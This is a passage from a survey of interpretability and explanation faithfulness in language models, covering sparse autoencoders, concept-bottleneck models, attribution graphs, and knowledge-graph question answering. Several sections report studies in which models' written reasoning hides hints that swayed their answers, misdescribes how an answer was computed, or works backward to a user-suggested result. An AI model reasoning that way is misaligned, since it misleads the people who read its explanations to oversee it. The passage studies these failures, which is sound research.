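Circuit analysis tries to establish use. Its raw material is awkward, since a single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j, \quad \text{with most } a_j = 0.$$

Each $d_j$ is a feature, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate it. One well-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers then trace which features in early layers feed which features in later ones, and test the resulting circuit by interfering with it. To explain the answer "Spielberg", a researcher would run the question, find a feature that seems to represent "American", switch it off, and see whether probability moves from Spielberg to Hooper.

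This improves on the probe because it changes the computation and observes the result. Gao and colleagues say such interventions explain single cases more faithfully, but that the findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behavior. The dictionary's approximation is another weakness, because it may leave out what mattered.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs raise the more basic objection that nothing in training made the model compute with these features, since they were fitted afterwards. They cite research in which dictionaries trained from different random starting points came out different. This objection is stronger against the names people give to features than against interventions that work. If switching off a direction changes the answer, the model was using something along that direction, however it was found.

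### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation. It focuses on models that help decide on bail, parole, loans and medical treatment. Most explanation methods of the time fitted a second, simpler model to the original model's predictions. Rudin argues that such an explanation can't be fully faithful, because if it reproduced everything the original computed, nobody would need the original. And if the explanation is wrong in one case in ten and users can't tell which cases those are, they have no good reason to trust it in any.

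Rudin's most telling example is an explanation that predicts well but is false. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that criminal history and age are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can match the scores even if COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

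Rudin also argues that a model need not be opaque to be accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpretable models helped the team find errors in the data and so improve the predictions. Rudin therefore suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

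The argument from imperfect copying applies to explanations that imitate the model, which a leave-one-out score does not do. The score correctly measures the effect of one deletion, but people may infer more from it than that. The COMPAS example carries over better to language models. A chain of triples from the Best Actor Oscar to Spielberg can agree with the model's answer every time, as ProPublica's formula largely agreed with COMPAS, even though the model may have used none of those triples.

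Rudin's claim about accuracy carries over least well to language models, and she herself limits it mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A question in English has no such columns. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still presents the trade-off as the general pattern, with rule lists and decision trees easy to read but often weak on complex tasks, and deep networks strong on those tasks but hard to read. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that most companies lack the expertise to design their own interpretable models, so they must choose between basic ones that can't compete and ready-made language models that can. (Andreas Madsen is a coauthor of both this paper and the one from Guide Labs.) Rudin's proposed rule has no effect here because it applies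 only where an interpretable model of equal quality exists, and for years nobody had one that could answer open questions in ordinary language.

Madsen and colleagues (2024) are just as critical of designs that claim to be interpretable, because often only one part is readable. Attention weights, for instance, show how much each intermediate result counts, but an opaque network produces those results and may already have mixed the words together. A high weight on the position of "American" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the word mattered. They think both camps have repeatedly announced methods that later research undermined.

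### Concepts built into a language model

A concept bottleneck is the design that has come furthest. Koh and others introduced the standard form in 2020, for classification. The model first predicts a list of named concepts $c$ from the input $x$, and then predicts the label $y$ from the concepts alone:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; c \;\longrightarrow\; y.$$

A news classifier might first score a story for "mentions an election" and "mentions a match result", then use those scores to choose between politics and sport. The scores explain the label because the classifier uses them to choose it. If it has mistaken a club's leadership vote for a national election, an editor can set the election score to zero and see the label change.

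No list of concepts contains everything a task needs, so many designers add a side channel of unlabeled information $z$, making $y$ depend on both $c$ and $z$. Gao and colleagues still class these hybrids as built-in, but concede that the hybrids give up some fidelity for performance. Leakage is a subtler problem. A unit labeled "sports" may also carry information about gender, in which case the unit does affect the output, but its label misleads readers about why.

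The position paper *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that research on language models has only recently begun to make concepts an explicit principle of the models' core structure. Gao and colleagues surveyed several other designs, such as networks that route each input to a few specialized modules, and found that researchers had tested most of them only at small or moderate scale.

The Guide Labs paper is the most ambitious attempt so far. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights. Madsen and colleagues first had a language model tag 44 million passages, then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller program to label about 11 billion passages of training text. To check the concept names, they showed people a concept's characteristic words and candidate names for it. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for names that other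 people had written.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions in blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right as ordinary models do. Training hides random tokens behind a mask symbol, so the model learns to treat the symbol as missing information, and the team uses it as the baseline for integrated gradients. Training has therefore prepared the model for an algorithm that people normally apply afterwards.

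Between the main network and the output sits the concept module. It splits the final hidden state into a weighted sum of known concepts $K_i$, a weighted sum of unknown concepts $U_j$ that the model develops without labels (about three times as many), and a remainder $\varepsilon$. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of any token splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i K_i^{\top} W_y + \sum_j u_j U_j^{\top} W_y + \varepsilon^{\top} W_y,$$

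where $k_i$ and $u_j$ are the strengths of the concepts and $W_y$ is the output layer's list of numbers for token $y$. If the logit of "Spielberg" were 10, the module might report 2.5 from a concept such as "film directing", 1.5 from "awards", 5 from unknown concepts and 1 from the remainder.

The split is exact, as the team says, but only because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. Madsen and colleagues recognize that a split can be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous", and their training penalizes this. They set five conditions for a built-in explanation: the readable variables take part in the computation, their scores predict what an edit will do, the edits resemble states from training, the variables' names fit, and the readable part covers enough of the output.

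Known and unknown concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of the logit contributions before instruction tuning and 89% after. Only the known concepts have human-readable names from the library, so the named share is smaller. The hidden state comes from an ordinary opaque transformer, so the module can show that "awards" pushed the output toward Spielberg, but not how the network got from the question to "awards".

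### How much it costs and how far it answers the critics

To test how the module affects prediction, the team trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without concepts, at compute budgets spanning a factor of about a thousand. Prediction error falls as a power of the compute. For the left-to-right models the exponent was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them, and for the diffusion models −0.053 and −0.072. A more negative exponent means a faster fall, so there was no sign of a penalty that grows with scale. However, the steeper fall is probably not a benefit of interpretability. With 33,000 concepts to store, the module makes up about 89% of a model with a 10-million-weight core, compared with 4% at 8 billion weights. Its large share holds back the smallest models and so exaggerates the improvement.

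There is no version of the 8-billion-weight model without the concept module, so the module's drawbacks at full size have to be judged by comparing the model with other developers' models.

| Model | Base version, average of seven tests | Instruction-tuned version, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
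| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The team's main claim is that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers, although they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This holds for the base version, which is 10% below the average of these five models. The instruction-tuned version, the kind people put questions to, is 26% below. The two versions were given different tests, so the results don't prove that instruction tuning widened the gap, but the 10% figure applies only to the base version. The table also doesn't show how much of either gap comes from interpretability and how much from less training and different data.

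A smaller result in the same paper is more direct evidence that building in explanations can reduce performance. The team tried removing the remainder, which would force everything through the concepts and bring coverage to 100%. Performance fell enough that they kept the remainder.

Building concepts into a model's computation does not guarantee that editing them will have the effect their labels suggest. Near the end of the main training run, the team tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its hidden states. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the direction was added. Naming the concept in the prompt scored higher than steering on a combined measure of content and fluency (1.16 against 1.02, on a scale up to 2). The team attributed this to the absence of such edits in training, and adding a phase that included them raised the steering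 score to 1.15. Designs with built-in concepts therefore need testing as much as post-hoc methods do.

The reply to Rudin was that nobody knows how to build an interpretable language model. Moshkovitz and colleagues also wrote this in 2026, but it now needs qualification. A design exists and works at 8 billion weights, and the experiments do not suggest that its overhead rises steeply with size. But Rudin's rule requires equal performance, and Steerling-8B trails models from 2024 by a wide margin and the leading systems of late 2026 by far more. Its developers also promise less than Rudin wanted, since they offer guarantees for particular questions about an output and explicitly do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

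Topics such as "film directing" and "awards" may well be part of what caused the model to answer "Spielberg", but a reader can't use them to check that factual answer. They don't include the facts that Spielberg is American and that Day-Lewis worked with him. A graph path, by contrast, consists of facts that anyone can check, but its role in the computation is uncertain.

### Written reasoning, retrieved sources and systems of several parts

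A chain of thought fits neither category well. Since the model reads its own earlier text as it continues, reasoning that comes before the answer is part of the computation and can affect the result. A rationale that comes after the answer can't have caused it, even if both are in the same paragraph. The 2024 paper by Madsen and colleagues puts self-explanations in a category of their own. The same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so the model could in principle report its own logic. But people train models on examples of what good explanations look like without knowing how the model works, so the training rewards explanations that sound right, whether or not they match the computation.

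Retrieved sources are also hard to classify as built-in or post-hoc explanations, but for a different reason. The lookup is built into a retrieval system, but a model that names Spielberg from memory does not use what the lookup returns. Some systems also add citations only after the answer is complete, which makes those citations post-hoc.

A system with several parts can be readable at one level and opaque at the next. Neural module networks, an older design that Madsen and colleagues discussed in 2024, turn a question into a small program such as `find-max-num(filter(find()))`. Anyone can follow the program, but each step is itself a neural network, and there is little guarantee that the "filter" step actually filters. Graph systems are layered in the same way. If ordinary code intersects the two sets of directors and prints the result, the triples determine the answer, and swapping the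 nationalities of Hooper and Spielberg is bound to change it. That change is no longer certain if a language model reads the query result and then writes the answer, so it matters at which stage the system uses the graph.

In all these cases the label "built-in" settles less than a direct question does: would the answer change if the explanation's content changed? For a piece of explanation $e$ and an altered version $e'$, with the question $x$ held fixed, the comparison is between

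$$p(y \mid x, e) \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid x, e').$$

For a chain of thought, one edits a step and lets the model continue. For a concept, one changes its strength, and for a graph path, one swaps a triple. Editing an attribution score has no effect, so one instead changes the word or fact that received the high score.

It also matters what the answer changes to. If swapping the two nationalities produced an unrelated name instead of "Tom Hooper", the edit probably just confused the model. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have recalled it from memory, or it may have found a second fact in the prompt that supports the same name, as with the duplicate facts that got a score of zero under leave-one-out.

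## Controlled tests of attribution scores, internal circuits and written reasoning

Researchers have tested explanations by changing a supposed cause of a model's answer and checking whether the answer changes. They have tested attribution scores, circuits inside the network and the reasoning that models write out, without using a knowledge graph.

### Deleting what the scores highlight

The usual test of an attribution method is to delete the highest-scoring words and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. Suppose that deleting "American" and "Oscar" from the running question lowers the probability of "Spielberg" from 0.60 to 0.15, while deleting two random words lowers it only to 0.55 (the numbers are invented). The larger drop would show that the highest-scoring words mattered to the answer.

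The test has the same weakness as leave-one-out, because deletion can break a sentence, and a broken sentence can lower the probability by itself. The test also favors scores calculated by deletion, because they measure nearly the same quantity as the test.

It is hard to know whether any such test measures faithfulness, because nobody has a stock of explanations known to be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made one for written explanations by editing what models treat as true. One copy of a model receives the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy receives the same falsehood about London. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer "No", but for different reasons. "No, because Berlin is the capital" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good metric $F$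 should score the matching explanation $e_i^{+}$ above the mismatched one $e_i^{-}$, and its "diagnosticity" is the share of $n$ pairs in which it does:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[F(e_i^{+}) > F(e_i^{-})\bigr].$$

Zaman and Srivastava tried seven metrics on two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with four kinds of task. Some of the metrics are deletion tests that remove reasoning instead of words in the question. "Filler tokens" replaces the reasoning with dots, and "early answering" cuts it off partway. A coin flip would score 0.50. On fact-checking questions, filler tokens scored 0.82 with Qwen but 0.28 with Gemma, and early answering scored 0.75 with Qwen and 0.42 with Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that truncated reasoning may be so unlike normal text that this alone lowers the model's scores.

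The most consistent metric measures whether rewording the reasoning changes the answer, which would suggest that the reasoning is unfaithful. It scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of model and task, but the margin was statistically significant in only five, and its best score was 0.61. On questions that need several facts, such as the Spielberg question, no metric was significantly better than chance.

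Some metrics scored close to zero, but these scores make them look worse than they are, because a pass-or-fail metric often gives both explanations the same mark and the formula counts a tie as a failure. With Qwen on fact-checking, the pass-or-fail version of the filler tokens metric scored 0.01, while the version that measures changes in probability scored 0.82. The approach also depends on the edits working. On the analogy task, a check of the edits succeeded for fewer than half of the pairs, so those scores are weak evidence.

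Attribution scores have a different problem with agents, which take many steps before they succeed or fail. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution with execution traces, which log an agent's actions, tool calls and observations. On an ordinary classification task, the attribution methods SHAP and LIME ranked features consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86, though a consistent ranking can still be wrong about the model. On the agent tasks in TAU-bench Airline and AssistantBench, attribution could identify kinds of behavior associated with success across many runs, but it could not reliably locate the failure in a particular run.

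Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model read each trace, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and mark violations of a list of requirements. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and was associated with a 49% lower probability of success. These are correlations, because the researchers did not alter any traces to see whether the outcomes changed. Difficult tasks could cause both the lost state and the failure. A trace does record which tools the agent called, which cannot be recovered from scores on the input.

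### Tracing a computation inside the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a substitute for part of the network that is easier to interpret. It has 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others in producing the next token. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. Its links represent influences inside a network, not facts about the world as in a knowledge graph. Because the diagram describes the substitute, they checked it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

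In one test, researchers prompted Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". The Texas step was therefore a cause of the answer, although the model never wrote it down. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to the kind of reasoning path a knowledge graph supplies, except that the researchers found it inside the model. The path was incomplete, because the diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

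Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic did not match the trace. Asked for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. The trace showed two parallel calculations, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other working out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, which were combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learns to do addition in a different way.

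The model gave that account only after answering, but the researchers also traced reasoning written before an answer. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the trace matched the written steps, including computing the root of 64. In another problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and then multiply it by 5. The prompt included an answer that a user had supposedly worked out by hand. When that answer was 4, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one, whereas in the square-root problem it always arrived at the correct answer, whatever the user suggested.

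These interventions provide better evidence than deleting a word, but they cover few cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it could not show why the model used the user's suggestion. And they had a good idea of what they would find when they chose the cosine prompt, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not.

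### Planting hints and errors in written reasoning

A chain of thought can affect the answer that follows it, but nothing forces the model to use it. For a question $x$, reasoning $c$ and answer $y$, the probability of the answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c).$$

In practice the model generates a single $c$ and then an answer. The last factor includes $x$ as well as $c$, so the model can take the answer straight from the question and ignore what it has written. In a strict concept bottleneck the last factor would be $p(y \mid c)$, which rules out this shortcut. Anthropic similarly asks whether the steps its own models write are the ones they actually took or "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

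So-called reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, have made the question more pressing, but the standard experiment predates them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts how in 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with biasing features, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues truncated the reasoning of Claude models, reworded it and added mistakes to it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

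In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, kept the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, and the reasoning that left it out tended to be longer. When further training with rewards taught a model to exploit hints, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

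Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights and 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. Some hints were attributed to a Stanford professor, some to an earlier conversation in which the model had supposedly chosen the option, and others to a supposed stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted option, and a judging model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It was lowest for hints about an earlier conversation (35.5%) and highest for hints from the stolen key (79.4%).

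The new figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier one. Young gives likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment in the judging. The judging procedure alone can change the result substantially. For the professor hints, one procedure found acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases and another in 97.3%. Percentages from different hint studies are therefore hardly comparable.

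Reasoning models usually produce a separate final response after their thinking. In a rougher keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who reads only the final response may therefore miss an influence that is stated in the thinking text.

These experiments assume that the hint caused the switch. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that single runs aren't definitive because models can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Young set the software to minimize this variation, but still compared one run with the hint against one without. Repeating the run without the hint would show how often answers switch anyway. Planted hints are also artificial, although *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025)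 reports unfaithful reasoning under naturally worded prompts too. In that study, models justified systematically biased answers without stating the bias, and used plainly illogical shortcuts to simplify problems.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) instead changes the reasoning itself. The benchmark contains 7,186 pieces of flawed reasoning, written with the help of a language model, each arguing for a wrong answer to a particular problem. Han and colleagues place the flawed text at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. The output passes only if it is consistent both with and without the planted text, and the planted text changes the position taken in the reasoning or the answer. If the planted reasoning argues for option B and the model answers A without saying what was wrong, the output fails, which the paper calls a silent correction.

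Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because they were inconsistent after the planted error. The pass rate was 24% on writing code and 28% on mathematics, but 70% on legal questions, where several positions are defensible. Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-32B passed 73% of the time and the 8-billion-weight version 42%, but GPT-OSS-120B passed 28% and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B 32%.

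Han and colleagues could compare training methods in two families of models. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, after training on worked examples lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. They suspect that the rewards depend on the format and the final answer, not on whether the reasoning leads to that answer. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples barely changed MiMo-7B's pass rate, which ended at 59%, so the method doesn't always cause such a drop.

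The pass rate can penalize honest reasoning. Under Han and colleagues' definition, a model fails if it openly identifies the planted error and returns to its original position, because neither the position in its reasoning nor its answer has changed. A careful reader would want the model to do this. Consistency failures are better evidence because they show reasoning that does not match the answer. A model may also treat the planted text differently from reasoning it wrote itself.

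### Predicting what a model will do next

The hint tests check whether an explanation leaves something out. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They reason that it should help if it describes how the model decides. They also argue that hint tests will become less informative as models improve, because better models are less likely to be misled by the hints.

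In one of their tasks, a model judges from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, must then guess the first model's verdict on another patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

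where $A$ is the predictor's accuracy and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues drew most of the second cases from real records that differ from the first in at most two features. The altered input therefore looks as natural as the original, which avoids the problem with deleting words. When they tried an earlier method for generating altered cases on breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with five predictors.

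Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with average gains between 11% and 37%. The gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car was about to kill four men, and swerving would kill four women instead. GPT-5.2 declined to swerve, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it did swerve when the sexes were swapped. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors into guessing wrong.

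Roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. A model's own explanation was consistently better, so it seems to carry some information that another model lacks. But much of what helps the predictor is probably a sensible account of the task rather than the model's knowledge of itself.

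*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares attribution scores with written reasoning in a similar test. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, using 1,204 question pairs. To make the scores readable, Hong and Roth put the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

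| Explanation given to the predictor | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highest-scoring sentence with its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
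| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Single words barely helped the predictor, although most attribution displays highlight them. Rewording the evidence to make it more fluent also removed most of its value to the predictor.

Hong and Roth conclude that most of the large gain from reasoning comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the predictor was guessing Llama's answers, and still added 18.2 on average when it was guessing the other models' answers. For example, one question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the predictor correctly changed its guess from a date to no answer. Since that fact is about the passage, other models' reasoning might have included it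 too. Both studies used language models as predictors, so neither shows how much people would learn from the same explanations.

### How an explanation can help and still omit a cause

Suppose a model that assesses heart disease relies heavily on the patient's age but also follows any expert opinion in the prompt, and its explanation mentions only age. Someone who reads the explanation will better predict the model's verdict on the next patient, who is ten years older, so it earns a positive score from the method of Mayne and colleagues. If a professor's opinion is then added and the verdict changes, the same explanation fails the hint test. Both results are correct. Patient records contain no planted opinions, so an explanation that omits their influence doesn't lose any of its prediction score. The hint test measures only whether the explanation mentions the planted opinion, regardless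 of what else it gets right.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a related argument that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A few sentences cannot list everything that influenced a network's answer. A hint may also act through the reasoning without appearing in it. If the hint says that a professor favors Tom Hooper, a model might write at length about Hooper's work with Colin Firth, skip the question of nationality and answer "Hooper". The reasoning would then help cause the answer without mentioning the professor. One can test for this by keeping the reasoning that the model wrote under the hint, removing the hint from the question and checking whether the answer still moves toward Hooper. Using this type of analysis, called causal mediation, Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning can carry part of a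 hint's effect without mentioning the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is mixed. On three small models, the hint test labeled at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful. In many settings, the filler-token test counted more than 20% of those cases as faithful, but it was one of the tests that had performed erratically in their own study of metrics. They also generated many samples for each question. With professor hints, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks, extra samples made little difference. A model that mentions the professor once in 16 attempts can evidently do so, but a user normally reads only one attempt. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint does not by itself prove unfaithfulness.

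An explanation that improves predictions of a model's answers by a third is useful to someone who wants a general idea of how the model decides, even if the explanation has gaps. It is much weaker evidence of why the model gave one particular answer, because an explanation can predict the model's other answers well and still be wrong about that one.

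## Systems that answer from a knowledge graph, and their benchmark results

A system that looks up facts in a knowledge graph can show the user those facts instead of prompting the model to explain its answer. What the facts explain depends on when the system uses the graph and on what produces the final answer. The table sorts the possibilities into five stages, illustrated with the toy graph of Oscar winners and directors.

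| Stage at which the graph enters | What happens with the toy graph | What produces the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Software fetches triples about the winners and directors and adds them to the question | Language model |
| Search | The model starts at "Best Actor Oscar" and chooses which link to follow next | Language model |
| Writing | Software blocks any token that would take a stated path out of the graph | Language model, once the block is off |
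| Query | A program turns the question into a database query | Database |
| Check | Software looks for triples that fit an answer the model has already given | Language model, before the lookup |

### The usual questions and how papers score them

Most papers test their systems on two sets of questions, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). Both use Freebase, a collaborative database with about 88 million entities and 126 million triples. People wrote the WebQSP questions from search queries. A typical one is "who is the head coach of inter milan?" According to *KG-TRACES*, 64% of the test questions take one step through the graph and the rest take two.

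CWQ extends WebQSP's queries into longer ones. Park and colleagues count 1,546 compositions, which chain relations together; 1,575 conjunctions, which combine conditions; and 410 comparatives and superlatives. The Oscar question would be both a composition and a conjunction. About a fifth of CWQ's questions take three or more steps. But *Code-on-Graph* (2026) lists only 34 query templates for WebQSP and 174 for CWQ, so a system trained on these sets can learn many of the patterns in advance.

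By convention, each test question also comes with its names already matched to nodes in the graph, as *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) explains. Users don't supply these matches, so a system answering their questions has to match the names itself.

Papers score the answers in several ways. Hits@1 counts a question as correct if the system's top answer is correct. Hit is looser and counts it as correct if any answer in the output is correct, whereas exact match requires the complete set of correct answers and nothing else. If a system answered the Oscar question with "Hooper and Spielberg", the answer would be a success under Hit and a failure under exact match, and its F1 would be 0.67. The choice of measure greatly affects the score. Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, gave open language models the facts selected by an existing retriever, SubgraphRAG. On WebQSP the result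 was 78.6% by Hit but 43.9% by exact match, and on CWQ it was 54.3% and 27.0%.

### Facts in the prompt

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to write a plan before it sees any facts. The plan is a relation path, meaning a sequence of relations without entities, such as *winner* → *worked with*. Software follows this plan from "Best Actor Oscar" and finds two paths in the toy graph, one ending at Hooper and one at Spielberg. The model then reads both paths and answers. The paper writes the process as

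$$P(a \mid q, \mathcal{G}) = \sum_{z} P(a \mid q, z, \mathcal{G})\, P(z \mid q),$$

where $q$ is the question, $\mathcal{G}$ the graph, $z$ a plan and $a$ the answer. In practice the system uses the three most probable plans.

Every path the system retrieves exists in the graph, and the log is proof that the model received it before answering. This gives good provenance for the prompt's contents. Retrieval is built in, but the model can still answer without using the paths. In the toy case, neither path includes a nationality, so unless another plan fetches one, the model has to choose between Hooper and Spielberg from memory.

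An example from the paper has the same gap. The system was asked for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. It retrieved two paths that use identical relations and pass through the St. Louis Cardinals, one ending at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. The model correctly answered "Busch Stadium" and cited the first path as its reason. But the same reasoning supports Roger Dean Stadium equally well, so the path doesn't explain why the model preferred Busch Stadium.

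An ablation test, which removes or replaces parts of a system, provides better evidence that the paths matter. On WebQSP, Reasoning on Graphs reached an F1 score of 70.8 with its planned paths, 49.7 with no paths and 35.2 with random paths from the graph. A model that ignored the paths would have stayed near 49.7, so the paths must have changed many of its answers. On CWQ, the planned paths also raised the score, from 33.8 to 56.2, but random paths raised it slightly too, to 37.6. A user can't tell from these averages whether the path shown beside a particular answer made a difference.

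The training data also have a weakness, because the plan to imitate for each question is the shortest path from an entity in the question to the correct answer, and that path can ignore part of the question. In the toy graph, the shortest path from "American" to Spielberg is the nationality triple, which ignores the Oscar and would fit any American director. Such shortcuts seem to be common. When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured CWQ questions by the shortest path in *Decoding on Graphs*, only 29% needed more than one step, compared with 78% in *KG-TRACES*. The two teams prepared their questions and graphs differently, so shortcuts may not explain the whole difference.

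Retrieving more paths makes it more likely that the answer is among them, but it also adds noise. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Reasoning Path*, argue that language models often struggle to tell valid knowledge from redundant knowledge, so their system ranks and prunes the paths before the model reads them. A user who sees only the remaining paths should know that the system removed others.

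Microsoft's GraphRAG, from 2024, builds its graph from a collection of documents, using a language model to extract entities and relations. The system groups related entities into communities, has the model summarize each community, and can then answer questions from the summaries. Li and colleagues also built graphs from text for one of their tests, using a language model to turn ten passages per question into triples. The model that answered was not given the passages. Because a model generates the triples in such graphs, a reader who wants to check them needs a link from each triple to its source passage.

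### A search that the model directs

Think-on-Graph, a system from 2023, has the model explore the graph one step at a time. At each entity, the model rates the available relations, follows the most promising ones and then rates the entities it reaches. It keeps only the few best partial paths, a procedure known as beam search. The model answers when it judges that it has enough facts.

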